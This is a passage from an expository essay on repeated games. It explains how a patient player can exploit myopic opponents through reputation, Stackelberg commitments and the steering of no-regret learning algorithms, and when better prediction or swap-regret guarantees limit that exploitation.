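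The myopic player is willing to choose even Left only if the patient player chooses Down at least half the time. If the patient player chooses Down with probability p, Left earns the myopic player 2 and Middle earns it 3 − 2p. But against Left, Down earns the patient player −1 and Up earns it 0. So the myopic player can punish with Left only if the patient player cooperates by choosing Down that often, which earns the patient player an average of −1/2 or less in those rounds.

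Fudenberg and colleagues show how to make a patient player cooperate in its own punishment. In one of their constructions, applied here with a discount factor of 0.9 for the patient player, a public random draw after each round determines whether the punishment ends. If the patient player chose Up, the punishment always continues. If it chose Down, the punishment ends with a probability of about 5.6 percent, and the patient player then earns 2 in every round. This chance of release exactly offsets the 1 that the patient player gives up by choosing Down, so it is willing to choose each row half the time. The myopic players sacrifice nothing by choosing Left, because no other action would earn any of them more in that round.

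The constraint also explains why the patient firm is guaranteed at least 9 in the duopoly when the firms can choose any quantity. A rival that cared about the future could threaten to produce 12 units, which would push the price to zero and leave the patient firm with nothing, but a myopic rival would never produce that much.

### When myopic players walk away

Myopic players can still hurt a patient player without sacrificing anything. Customers who expect a firm to cheat them take their business elsewhere, and the firm may behave well to keep them. The product-choice game, with Mailath and Samuelson's payoffs, illustrates this. The firm's payoff is listed first.

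| | Customized product | Standardized product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, low effort always gives the firm a higher payoff, so customers choose the standardized product and each side gets 1. Suppose instead that the game repeats, and customers expect high effort until the firm slacks, and low effort forever after. A firm that slacks once gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, and 1 instead of 2 in every later round. The firm therefore gains nothing by slacking if its discount factor is at least one half.

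The customers punish the firm without meaning to. Once they expect low effort, they get a payoff of 1 from the standardized product and 0 from the customized one, so they would switch even if switching didn't affect the firm. Each customer is only protecting its own payoff in its own round, but their switching lowers the firm's payoff by 1 in every round.

The threat of losing customers deters a firm from cheating only if the firm would lose more in future profits than it would gain at once. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) study firms that keep their promises only because customers might not come back. They find that deterring such a firm requires a price sufficiently above the production costs it could recover by leaving the market, which is generally higher than the price under perfect competition. Customers may therefore lose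 nothing by leaving a firm that cheats, but they have to pay higher prices beforehand for the threat of leaving to work.

Customers' choices also depend on what they take past behavior to mean. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a firm's past conduct is linked to its expected future conduct in some equilibria but not in others. In another equilibrium of the same game, customers expect low effort whatever the firm has done before, so they always choose the standardized product and the firm has no reason to exert high effort. In the standard repeated game, the situation after any history is the same as at the start, so a long record of high effort doesn't by itself give customers a reason to expect more of it. A myopic customer who understands this still can't move the market to the better equilibrium, because choosing the customized product from a firm that exerts low effort lowers the customer's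 payoff by 1 today.

Myopic customers also can't commit to punishing a firm for past low effort. Suppose a firm exerted low effort yesterday but is certain to exert high effort today. The customized product then gives the customer 3 and the standardized one gives 2, so the customer buys the customized product. A punishment meant to last several rounds can therefore end early.

Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study a large society whose members meet at random and keep records of past defaults for a limited time. The natural punishment for a defaulter is to exclude them for a while. But if a borrower with one round of exclusion left would repay a loan now to avoid starting a new period of exclusion, a lender profits by lending to them, and the exclusion in effect ends a round early. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and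 so on back to the default. Bhaskar and Thomas find that if people can see exactly how long ago each default happened, exclusion cannot be sustained and trust breaks down. Their result covers equilibria that survive small private variations in the players' payoffs.

Less detailed records can solve the problem. An earlier version of the study, *Community Enforcement of Trust* (2018), describes records that don't distinguish between recent defaulters and those close to a clean record. Someone deciding whether to trust a defaulter then can't tell which ones are safe, so the risk of meeting a bad one keeps them all excluded. More precise information makes each act of trust safer but weakens the punishment that made people trustworthy. Similarly, in the two-firm game, an accurate forecast helps the myopic firm in each round but gives the patient firm a reason to make 6 units.

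In the product-choice game, the customer can discipline the firm by walking away, because the customer's best response to expected bad treatment also hurts the firm. In the two-firm game, however, the myopic firm's best response to the patient firm's 6 units is to cut its own output to 3. This protects the myopic firm, but it also rewards the patient firm for producing 6 units.

### An equilibrium that penalizes leniency

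When its rival makes 3 units, the patient firm is still tempted to make 4 instead of 6. It needs a reason to stay at 6, and the myopic firm's correct predictions can provide one.

Suppose both firms follow these rules:

- As long as the patient firm has made 6 units in every earlier round, it makes 6 and the myopic firm makes 3.
- If the patient firm has ever made 4 units, both firms make 4 in every round.

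Neither firm can gain by breaking the rules. The myopic firm expects the patient firm to follow them, and its best response is to make 3 units when the patient firm makes 6 and 4 units when the patient firm makes 4. After a lenient round, the patient firm also does best to make 4, because (4,4) is the one-shot equilibrium and no later change in its output would restore the old pattern. Before then, the patient firm could gain in the short run only by making 4 units while its rival still makes 3. It would earn 2 more in that round but 2 less in every later round (16 instead of 18), a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) if its discount factor is δ. It therefore keeps making 6 if δ is at least 1/2.

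So (6,3) can continue in every round if the patient firm is patient enough. The myopic firm is exploited even though it correctly predicts 6 units each time and also correctly predicts what would follow a lenient round.

In this equilibrium, the patient firm loses profit if it is lenient. If it makes 4 units once, the myopic firm concludes that it will make 4 from then on and raises its own output to 4. The patient firm's profit then falls by 2 a round, while the myopic firm's rises from 9 to 16. The myopic firm thus helps to enforce the arrangement that harms it, just by taking the most profitable action in each round.

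A rival with more foresight might want to encourage the patient firm's leniency by not raising its own output in response. If it kept making 3 units after the patient firm made 4, the patient firm could keep earning 20 and the rival would earn 15, so both would be better off than at (6,3). The myopic firm can't encourage leniency this way, because it won't give up the extra 1 it earns by making 4 against 4. A myopic firm that was slow to notice the change might make 3 for a few more rounds by mistake, but one that models the patient firm accurately doesn't make that mistake.

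The penalty doesn't have to last forever. Suppose that after a lenient round both firms make 4 units for two rounds and then return to (6,3). The patient firm gains 2 from its leniency and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. These losses are enough to deter it if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a discount factor δ of about 0.62 or more. One round of (4,4) would never be enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now.

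### Which equilibrium will the firms play?

Besides (6,3) in every round, the firms can play (4,4) in every round, whatever has happened before, since neither can gain by changing its output alone. Fudenberg and colleagues characterize the full range of equilibrium payoffs for a single patient player whose opponents see its past actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. Each combination of strategies in which the opponents best-respond has a lowest payoff among the actions the patient player might use, and the player's highest equilibrium payoff is the greatest of these lowest payoffs. In the two-firm game this is 18, and the patient firm, if patient enough, can earn any average from 16 to 18 in some equilibrium.

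Fudenberg and colleagues reach the values in between with what they call target strategies. The short-run players track how much the patient player has earned and compare it with a target. Suppose the target in the two-firm game is an average of 17 and the patient firm's discount factor is 0.9. The patient firm makes 6 units and its rival makes 3 when the patient firm's total is behind the pace needed to reach the target, and both make 4 when it is ahead. At first, the firms alternate between (6,3) and (4,4), so the myopic firm earns 9 in one round and 16 in the next.

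If the patient firm tries to earn more by making 4 units in the first round, when its rival makes 3, it earns 20 and gets further ahead of its target. Both firms then make 4 for three rounds instead of one. Whatever the patient firm does, its average earnings can't rise above 17. Myopic firms can therefore limit how much a patient firm takes from them, even though each one only best-responds. But the target depends on a shared expectation about how the patient firm's record will affect its later output. No myopic firm has a reason to help establish a lower target, because that would mean accepting a loss now to benefit later rounds.

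Fudenberg and colleagues mention the patient player's favorite equilibrium as one candidate for the solution when there is a single long-run player. This choice might seem natural because the patient player has the most at stake. Dekel and Farrell (1990), in *One-Sided Patience with One-Sided Communication Does Not Justify Stackelberg Equilibrium*, object that a player who could select an equilibrium at the start could presumably select again later.

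Their objection undermines the penalty on leniency. Suppose the patient firm makes 4 units once and earns 20. Under the rules, the firms must then play (4,4), which would earn it 16 a round. But if it persuaded its rival to accept (6,3) at the start, it can propose returning to (6,3) now and earn 18 a round again. A penalty that the patient firm can cancel doesn't deter it, so it would make 4 units whenever that earned more in the current round. Its rival would foresee this and make 4 as well.

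Dekel and Farrell formalize the requirement by calling an equilibrium "weakly reselection-proof" if the patient player's payoff from any point onward is the same whatever has happened before. The patient player then has no future reward or penalty to consider, so it too chooses its best response for the current round, and the players must be in a one-shot equilibrium in every round. If a game has several one-shot equilibria, the patient player may be able to pick the one it prefers. The two-firm game has only one, (4,4), so a patient firm that can always reselect earns 16 and doesn't exploit its rival.

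The myopic firm would have this protection because its opponent cannot bind itself. How much it can rely on the protection depends on where its expectations come from. If they come from the patient firm's announcements, it is hard to see why the myopic firm would believe the first announcement and ignore the next. But if they come from a settled custom in the market, the patient firm may be unable to talk the myopic firm out of them after a lenient round, in which case the penalty remains effective. Dekel and Farrell leave room for such an explanation when they ask why a player should be able to select an equilibrium but not reselect it.

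They also acknowledge that uncertainty about the patient player can support the exploitative outcome. If its opponents think it might always prefer its Stackelberg action, it can gain by imitating a player that does. They set this possibility aside to study cases where everyone knows that the patient player has no such preference. A myopic firm with an accurate model is in that position, because it knows its rival would earn more by making 4 units in any single round. But it can't work out from its rival's goals alone whether to expect (4,4) or (6,3) in every round, since both are equilibria.

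## Does learning the opponent's strategy faster or better limit the loss?

If a myopic firm can't tell from its rival's goals whether to expect 4 units or 6, it can still learn from what the rival does. Economists first studied this kind of learning in a game about a chain store.

### The chain-store game

In each round of the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten described in 1978, an established firm faces one possible competitor. If the competitor enters the market, the firm either fights it or accommodates it. Wolitzky writes two of the payoffs as letters, which the table replaces with numbers that meet his conditions. The established firm's payoff is listed first.

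| | Competitor enters | Competitor stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm fights** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Firm accommodates** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose there are 1,000 competitors and everyone knows the payoffs. If the last one enters, the firm accommodates it, because nobody is left to deter. The last competitor foresees this and enters. Fighting the second-to-last competitor would achieve nothing, so the firm accommodates that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Every competitor enters, and the firm earns 0 in each round.

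Selten called this a paradox because the firm would seem to do better by fighting early entrants to scare off the rest. Trockel (1986) notes that the formal analysis does not confirm the deterrence Selten found plausible. Wolitzky asks what competitor 101 should do if the firm has fought all of the first 100, even though the theory predicted accommodation each time.

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the paradox by supposing that competitors see a small chance that the firm is "tough" and always fights. Competitors then can't be certain that an ordinary firm will accommodate the first entrant. If an ordinary firm were certain to accommodate, a single fight would convince everyone that the firm was tough and deter all later entry.

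In the equilibrium that Wolitzky presents, every competitor stays out until a final stretch of rounds, whose length depends on the initial doubt but not on the number of competitors. In a long game the firm therefore averages close to 2 a round. Most competitors earn 0, although each would have earned 1 in a single-round game. So they are exploited even though each does the best it can given its beliefs.

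This result depends on which kind of firm the competitors think they might face. For example, a small chance that the firm always accommodates would change nothing. Wolitzky also describes Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 result that, in games among long-run players, a suitably chosen commitment can support almost any payoffs better than those of a one-shot equilibrium. A more general theory of reputation had to work without specifying exactly which commitments the opponents consider possible.

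### How often the myopic player can be wrong

Levine and Fudenberg found such a theory for a patient player who faces a series of myopic ones. Suppose the myopic players assign a positive probability, however small, to the patient player being committed to its Stackelberg action. They may also consider many other commitments possible. In every Nash equilibrium, a patient enough player then earns close to its Stackelberg payoff or more.

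The proof counts the rounds in which a myopic player can fail to respond as the patient player wants. In the two-firm game, let μ be the patient firm's reputation, which here is the probability the myopic firm assigns to the patient firm being committed to 6 units. Let p be the probability the myopic firm assigns to the patient firm making 6 units this round, whether or not it is committed. Suppose the patient firm makes 6 units in every round.

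1. A committed firm makes 6 for certain, so by Bayes' rule the reputation rises from μ to μ/p after each round. It never falls.
2. The myopic firm makes 4 units only if p is at most 1/2. Seeing 6 units in such a round at least doubles the reputation.
3. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reputation can double only a limited number of times.

If the reputation starts at μ₀, the myopic firm can produce 4 units in at most log μ₀ / log(1/2) rounds. In other games, the formula uses the threshold at which the desired response becomes best instead of 1/2.

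A reputation that starts at 1 percent can double with each wrong round, reaching 64 percent after six. The myopic firm must then expect 6 units with at least 64 percent probability, so it makes 3.

If the patient firm always makes 6 units, it earns 12 in each wrong round and 18 in every other round. It does worst if all the wrong rounds come first, because early rounds count most. With K wrong rounds and a discount factor of δ, it therefore earns at least 12 + 6δᴷ. Because this strategy is always available, the firm can't earn less in equilibrium.

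| Initial reputation | Most wrong rounds | Assured payoff when δ is 0.99 | Discount factor needed to be sure of more than 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 19 | 16.96 | 0.979 |
| 1 percent | 6 | 17.65 | 0.935 |
| 10 percent | 3 | 17.82 | 0.874 |
| Certainty | 0 | 18 | any |

Fast learning does little for the myopic firm. Over 100 rounds against a rival that always produces 6, a firm that is wrong six times earns 894 and one that is never wrong earns 900. Either learner would have earned 1,600 if both firms had played the one-shot equilibrium throughout. The faster learning raises the myopic firm's earnings by 6 and the patient firm's by 36, from 1,764 to 1,800.

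A better initial model can even make exploitation worthwhile for a less patient rival. Suppose the patient firm has a discount factor of 0.9 and can earn 16 by making 4 units. If its reputation starts at 1 percent, always making 6 may earn it as little as 15.19. If its reputation starts at 10 percent, always making 6 earns it at least 16.37, so it has a reason to produce 6 units because the myopic firm is quicker to expect them.

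The theorem also rules out an equilibrium in which both firms make 4 units in every round. With a reputation of 1 percent and a discount factor of 0.99, the patient firm must earn at least 17.65, which is more than it would earn in that equilibrium. The equilibrium is possible, though not guaranteed, when everyone knows for certain that the patient firm isn't committed.

The result requires little rationality. According to Wolitzky, it is enough that the myopic players best-respond to some strategy the patient player might follow, and that the patient player best-responds to their play.

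### What the bound leaves open

The patient player can earn this payoff without always playing its Stackelberg action. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* calculates the lowest share of rounds, weighted by the discount factor, in which a very patient player takes that action across all equilibria. Applying the method to the two-firm game gives a minimum share of one third.

The patient firm reaches that minimum by making either 4 or 6, with equal odds, in about two thirds of the rounds, while the myopic firm makes 3. In the remaining rounds both make 4. The patient firm averages 19 in the rounds where it randomizes and 16 in the others, or 18 overall. The myopic firm averages about 13.3, compared with 9 if the patient firm always makes 6. The theorem thus limits the patient firm's payoff to a fairly narrow range, while the myopic firm's payoff can vary widely but stays below 16.

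The theorem requires a stage game in which both players move at the same time. Levine and Fudenberg point out that otherwise different strategies may look the same to an observer. For example, if customers expect bad service and stay away from a shop, the shop can't show them good service, and their mistaken belief can last. In such games, the patient player can count only on the response to some strategy that looks the same as its own.

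The patient player's guaranteed payoff also depends on the myopic player caring only about what its opponent does. Wolitzky gives the example of diners who want to eat at a restaurant only if the cook is talented and hard-working. Steady effort convinces them that the effort will continue, but it may not convince them that the cook is talented. Harry Pei showed in 2020 that when the myopic player also cares about such traits, the patient player isn't always guaranteed its Stackelberg payoff. The guarantee still holds in some games, including a version of the restaurant example, where high effort is also good evidence of talent.

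### A reputation for randomizing

The patient firm can do still better if its rival thinks it might be committed to randomizing between 4 and 6 units. Making 6 units just over half the time would then earn it nearly 19 on average. If the rival were certain that the firm had no such commitment, the firm could sustain only 18, because it would stop randomizing unless each choice of 4 units were followed by a penalty that reduces its profit.

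Reputation removes the need for this penalty. The rival makes 3 because it expects the mixture to continue, and an occasional 4 is consistent with that mixture. The patient firm can copy the committed type by randomizing in the same way, so in equilibrium it earns at least what copying would bring. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, describe the same effect in the product-choice game. A patient firm can secure an average payoff of almost 2.5 if customers think it might be committed to choosing high effort slightly more than half the time, compared with at most 2 if they are certain it has no such commitment.

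A mixed strategy takes longer to learn, because a single round reveals little about the odds. Wolitzky mentions Olivier Gossner's proof of a limit on the myopic players' total expected prediction error. Suppose the myopic firm initially believes there is a 1 percent chance that its rival is the type that makes 6 units 60 percent of the time. Gossner's approach implies that a patient firm copying this mixture should expect at most about 229 wrong rounds, compared with 6 if it always makes 6 units.

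Whether the mixture is worthwhile depends on how patient the firm using it is. Once the myopic firm has learned the odds, the mixture earns the patient firm an average of 18.8 per round, compared with at most 18 from a steady output of 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mixture guarantees only about 14.1, because the early rounds count so heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it guarantees about 18.7, which is more than the steady output could earn. If the myopic firm learned the odds faster, the mixture would become worthwhile for less patient opponents too.

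### Learning from past payoffs

The myopic firm in these calculations starts with a list of possible opponents and updates its beliefs. Many learning algorithms don't model the opponent and instead choose actions according to how well each would have done in the past. Computer scientists judge such algorithms by their regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, against the same moves by the opponent. If the patient firm makes 6 in all of 100 rounds, and the learner makes 4 in ten of them and 3 in the rest, the learner earns 890. It would have earned 900 by always making 3, so its regret is 10.

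A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study how much a far-sighted opponent can earn against such an algorithm if it knows the learner's payoffs and maximizes its own undiscounted total over a long game. They compare the opponent's average payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a mixed strategy when ties go in its favor. The Stackelberg value in the two-firm game is 19.

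They prove that the opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no weakly dominated actions, meaning actions that others always match or beat. The opponent adjusts its mixture slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the best one, then plays that mixture every round. If the patient firm makes 6 units 51 percent of the time, making 3 earns the learner 0.02 more than making 4. Each round in which the learner makes 4 adds 0.02 to its expected regret, so a no-regret learner can make 4 in only a vanishing share of rounds.

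The small margin makes this slow. Suppose a learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100. It can make 4 in at most 100 rounds against a steady 6, where the margin is 1, but could do so in as many as 5,000 against the 51 percent mixture. As with beliefs about committed types, the lower the learner's regret, the sooner the opponent gets the response it wants.

### When the opponent can get more than the Stackelberg value

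Some learners do worse than a myopic player who models the opponent accurately. Deng and colleagues study "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. One common example is multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight that grows with its past payoffs. In the following game, an opponent can exploit this behavior. The opponent chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the opponent's payoff is listed first. The 0.01 stands in for a small number that, in the original, depends on the algorithm.

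| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would earn it 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against any column. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

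It can do much better by changing its behavior halfway. Suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the column with the best past total:

- During the first 500 rounds the learner settles on Left. By the end, Left would have earned a total of 5, Right 0 and Middle −500.
- When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round and falls behind Right after about five rounds.
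- Middle now gains 1 a round, but it started from −500 and catches up with Right only at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds.

The opponent earns about 990 in total, or nearly 1 a round, although its Stackelberg value is 0. The learner earns about 0 and has almost no regret, because no single column would have earned it more than 0 over the whole game.

The learner's mistake shows up in its swap regret, a stricter measure. Swap regret is the most a learner could have gained by replacing each action with a fixed substitute every time it played that action. This learner would have earned about 495 more if it had played Middle every time it played Right.

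Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Across all the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the opponent's average behavior in those rounds, or swapping it for another would bring a large gain. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent can earn when the learner best-responds to the opponent's mixture, so no sizable group of these rounds can earn the opponent more than that on average.

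The same ceiling holds for every no-regret learner if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions. With two actions, no regret implies no swap regret. The rival in the two-firm game has only two actions, so if it is a no-regret learner, the patient firm can't average more than the 19 it could get by committing to a mixture.

Accurate prediction gives the same protection more directly. A myopic player that knows the current odds in the three-column game would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Middle. Switching halfway would then earn the opponent −1 a round on average and the learner about 0.5. More generally, an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a player that best-responds to the true odds in every round. Better prediction can therefore take away whatever an opponent gains by misleading a slow learner, but not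 the Stackelberg value itself, which is already enough to exploit the myopic firm in the two-firm game.

### Learners built to resist steering

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it. A known method builds algorithms with low swap regret from ordinary no-regret ones.

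Exploitation is harder to resist when the learner has private information. For example, a buyer may value a product differently each day, while the seller knows only how likely each value is. Running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value does not always protect the buyer. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which a seller-like opponent can still beat its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round.

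Their solution measures regret over rules that specify an action for every private value. The number of such rules grows quickly, reaching 59,049 with just 3 actions and 10 possible values. Their algorithm's running time depends on that number, and they suspect that no algorithm is much faster.

An opponent may also struggle to find its best plan. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives an efficient way to exploit a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, where the best plan is to repeat one mixture. In other games, it shows that no efficient method can get within every desired percentage of the best result against a learner that best-responds to the opponent's past actions. This assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions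 cannot be solved quickly. The proof only shows that it is hard to distinguish a perfect total from one that is a single unit lower, so it left open whether an opponent could efficiently come close.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closes much of that gap. It shows that, under the same conjecture, there are games in which every efficient planner falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round. The result covers a wide range of mean-based learners and holds even if the planner knows the learner's algorithm and may randomize. In zero-sum games, however, a planner that simply best-responds to the learner's current action probabilities each round has an average shortfall that shrinks to zero.

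This difficulty does little to protect a learner. The hard games are specially constructed so that finding a good plan would also solve a hard problem about networks, whereas the plan in the three-column game takes one line to describe. An opponent that settles for the Stackelberg value doesn't need the best plan, and Assos and colleagues note that it can compute the necessary mixture efficiently.

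A learner may gain more by keeping its payoffs secret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs. It proves that no strategy secures the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner in every game, even if the opponent has narrowed those payoffs to two possibilities. Some no-regret learners can conceal which of the two is correct while giving up little payoff.

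Partial knowledge of the learner's algorithm can undo this protection. Zhang and colleagues show that the opponent can work out the learner's payoffs if the learner has two actions and keeps adjusting toward whichever pays more. The opponent experiments for a small share of the rounds and then commits to a strategy. In the two-firm game, a patient firm could vary how often it makes 6 units and watch when its rival starts moving toward 3.

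Brown and colleagues (2023) studied learners with low regret over every stretch of the game, not just over the whole. An opponent appears able to steer these learners even without knowing their payoffs in advance. They respond quickly and reliably when conditions change, which makes it easier to infer their payoffs.

### Why reputations fade

In the two-firm game, each firm sees every past output, so a reputation for always making 6 can last forever. Making 4 even once would end that reputation, and the patient firm may be unwilling to lose it. When opponents see only noisy signs of what a patient player did, the player can make small lapses without immediately losing its reputation, but the reputation eventually disappears.

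Cripps and colleagues prove that if a patient player isn't really committed, its myopic opponents almost surely learn this eventually, in every Nash equilibrium. The proof covers games in which any signal can follow any action, but enough signals reveal which action a player keeps taking. It applies to commitments that have a unique best response and aren't part of a one-shot equilibrium.

In the product-choice game, for example, high effort might produce a good sign 90 percent of the time and low effort 30 percent. After a long good record, customers treat one bad sign as bad luck, so the firm can slack now and then with almost no damage to its reputation. But if customers were sure that an uncommitted firm would always exert high effort, no sign would change their opinion of it, and slacking would do its reputation no harm. The uncommitted firm therefore has to behave differently from a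 committed one at least sometimes. Over the years those differences add up in the record, and customers work out which kind of firm they face.

The result is consistent with the high payoff that reputation secures, which also holds with noisy signs, because the two findings concern different parts of the game. In this example, a patient firm known to be uncommitted can average at most about 1.83, while a patient enough firm is assured of almost 2 if there is a little doubt that it is uncommitted. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 gives about 95 percent of the total weight to the first 300 rounds. If its reputation fades after that, its payoff measured from the start hardly changes. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* adds that the theorem does not determine how fast the reputation fades.

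In a series of short-run players, each player's payoff depends heavily on when it plays. Once the patient player's type is known, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without uncertainty about that type. If the firms in the two-firm game saw only noisy signs of output, play could approach (4,4), and late arrivals would then earn 16, much more than earlier ones had earned. The patient firm could also continue to exploit the short-run firms, since it may be able to sustain some exploitation even when its type is known.

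Reputations for randomized commitments fade in the same way even when everyone sees every action, because a single action is only noisy evidence of the odds. A patient firm's reputation for making 6 units 51 percent of the time would therefore fade in the two-firm game too.

A reputation can last if something keeps renewing the doubt. Wolitzky describes a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which there is a small chance each round that a new player, possibly a committed one, replaces the patient player. This assures the patient player a high payoff at every later date. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, the opponents' records expire. Their trust grows with the time since they were last exploited, and once that exploitation is no longer on record, the patient player exploits them again.

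## Which games harm a myopic player, and would a longer horizon help?

Whether a patient player's reputation harms a myopic opponent depends on what the reputation is for. In the two-firm game, the patient firm prefers to be known for making 6 units, which leaves the myopic firm with a profit of 9 instead of 16. In other games, the patient player prefers a reputation for behavior that leaves the myopic player unharmed or better off.

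### What the patient player wants to be known for

In a simple zero-sum game, the patient player hides a coin in one hand and the myopic player guesses which hand it is in. The patient player's payoff is listed first.

| | Guess left | Guess right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide left** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Hide right** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

A patient player known for always hiding the coin in its left hand would lose every round. It does best by hiding the coin in each hand half the time, which gives both players an average payoff of 0, as in the one-shot equilibrium. In every zero-sum game, a player's payoff in the one-shot equilibrium equals its minmax payoff. An accurate myopic player averages at least that much, so its opponent cannot exploit it.

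A commitment to high quality benefits both sides. Pei's *Lecture 6* (2021) gives a version of the product-choice game in which customers decide whether to buy. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, the firm prefers low quality whatever the customer does, so the customer stays away and both get 0. If the firm is known for high quality, the customer buys and both get 1. The firm could hurt its customers by committing to low quality, but it would lose their business.

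In the two-firm game, by contrast, the patient firm's most profitable commitment, making 6 units, leaves the myopic firm with its minmax payoff of 9. Schmidt (1992) calls this property "conflicting interests" in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. The two-firm game has it only because the patient firm can't make more than 6 units. Schmidt points out that ordinary quantity competition doesn't qualify, because a firm could flood the market and leave its rival with nothing. If the patient firm could make more than 6 units, its commitment to 6 would still hurt the myopic firm, but 9 would no longer be the myopic firm's minmax payoff.

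When firms compete on price instead of quantity, a myopic firm can gain from having a patient rival. Suppose each of two firms sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, again at no cost. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If the patient firm can commit to a price first, it charges about 4.29. The myopic firm's best response is to charge about 4.07, and it earns 33.2 while the patient firm earns 32.1. The patient firm raises its price because the myopic firm will then raise its own, and the myopic firm gains more because it slightly undercuts the patient firm.

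These two markets illustrate von Stengel's finding that the follower in a symmetric duopoly earns either less than it would in simultaneous play or more than the leader. The result requires a single symmetric equilibrium, and each player's payoff when it best-responds must move in only one direction as its opponent's choice rises. Von Stengel adds that it is hard to explain how firms would settle who moves first, since both want to lead when they compete on quantity and both want to follow when they compete on price.

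### When suspicion hurts both sides

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that a patient player's wish to look good now can destroy all the gains from trade, harming both the player and its customers. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the model with a mechanic who serves a series of motorists. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal odds, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists see which repairs earlier customers received but not whether they needed them.

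Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and a good mechanic, the wrong one is worth −2 to each, and staying home is worth 0. If everyone knew the mechanic was good, motorists would always hire him and both sides would get 1 per visit. But suppose there is a small chance that he is bad, and that motorists would stop hiring him after 100 engine replacements in a row. After 99, a patient good mechanic would do a tune-up whatever the car needed, because only a good mechanic ever does one. The next motorist foresees this and stays home, since a mechanic who always does the same repair is right half the time, which is worth −0.5 on average.

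The mechanic therefore loses his business after 99 replacements, so he would choose the wrong repair at the 99th. The same reasoning applies to the 98th, and so on back to the first. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, nobody ever hires this one once his discount factor is above 3/4. Without that assumption, motorists may hire him occasionally, but his payoff still shrinks toward zero as he becomes more patient.

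The motorists predict the mechanic's behavior correctly and protect themselves by staying away. Nobody exploits them, since the mechanic loses too. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid these losses if they all have long-run objectives. With these payoffs, a single lasting customer who was almost certain that the mechanic was good could accept one visit worth −0.5, let him prove himself with a tune-up, and earn 1 on every later visit. That would be worthwhile for a customer with a discount factor above 1/3. A myopic motorist has no reason to accept the initial loss, because the evidence only helps on later visits.

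### When myopia blocks extortion

An opponent can also threaten a player who cares about later rounds with lower payoffs in them. Celentani and colleagues illustrate this with a simultaneous-move prisoner's dilemma. The patient player's payoff is listed first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Patient player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

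A myopic opponent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the patient player does. Promises and threats about later rounds can't change that, so it always defects. The patient player then does best by defecting too, so both get 0.

An opponent that cares about later rounds can do better than a myopic one, or it can be exploited. Suppose the patient player repeats the pattern cooperate, cooperate, defect for as long as its opponent cooperates, and defects forever after any defection. If the opponent keeps cooperating, it earns 1, 1 and −1 in turn, an average of 1/3, while the patient player averages 4/3. This is worthwhile for an opponent with a discount factor of about 0.83 or more, because defecting earns at most one payoff of 2 followed by zeros. A more patient opponent would accept worse terms. As the patient player's share of cooperative rounds falls toward one half, its average approaches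 3/2 and the opponent's approaches 0.

Celentani and colleagues prove that a patient player can enforce terms close to these in every Nash equilibrium. The opponent must also be patient, though much less so, and must assign some probability to a wide range of simple committed strategies. Each player must also see the other's choices with some error. If each intended action goes wrong with probability 0.01, the patient player gets about 1.48. With less noise, the patient player needs to be more patient to get the same result.

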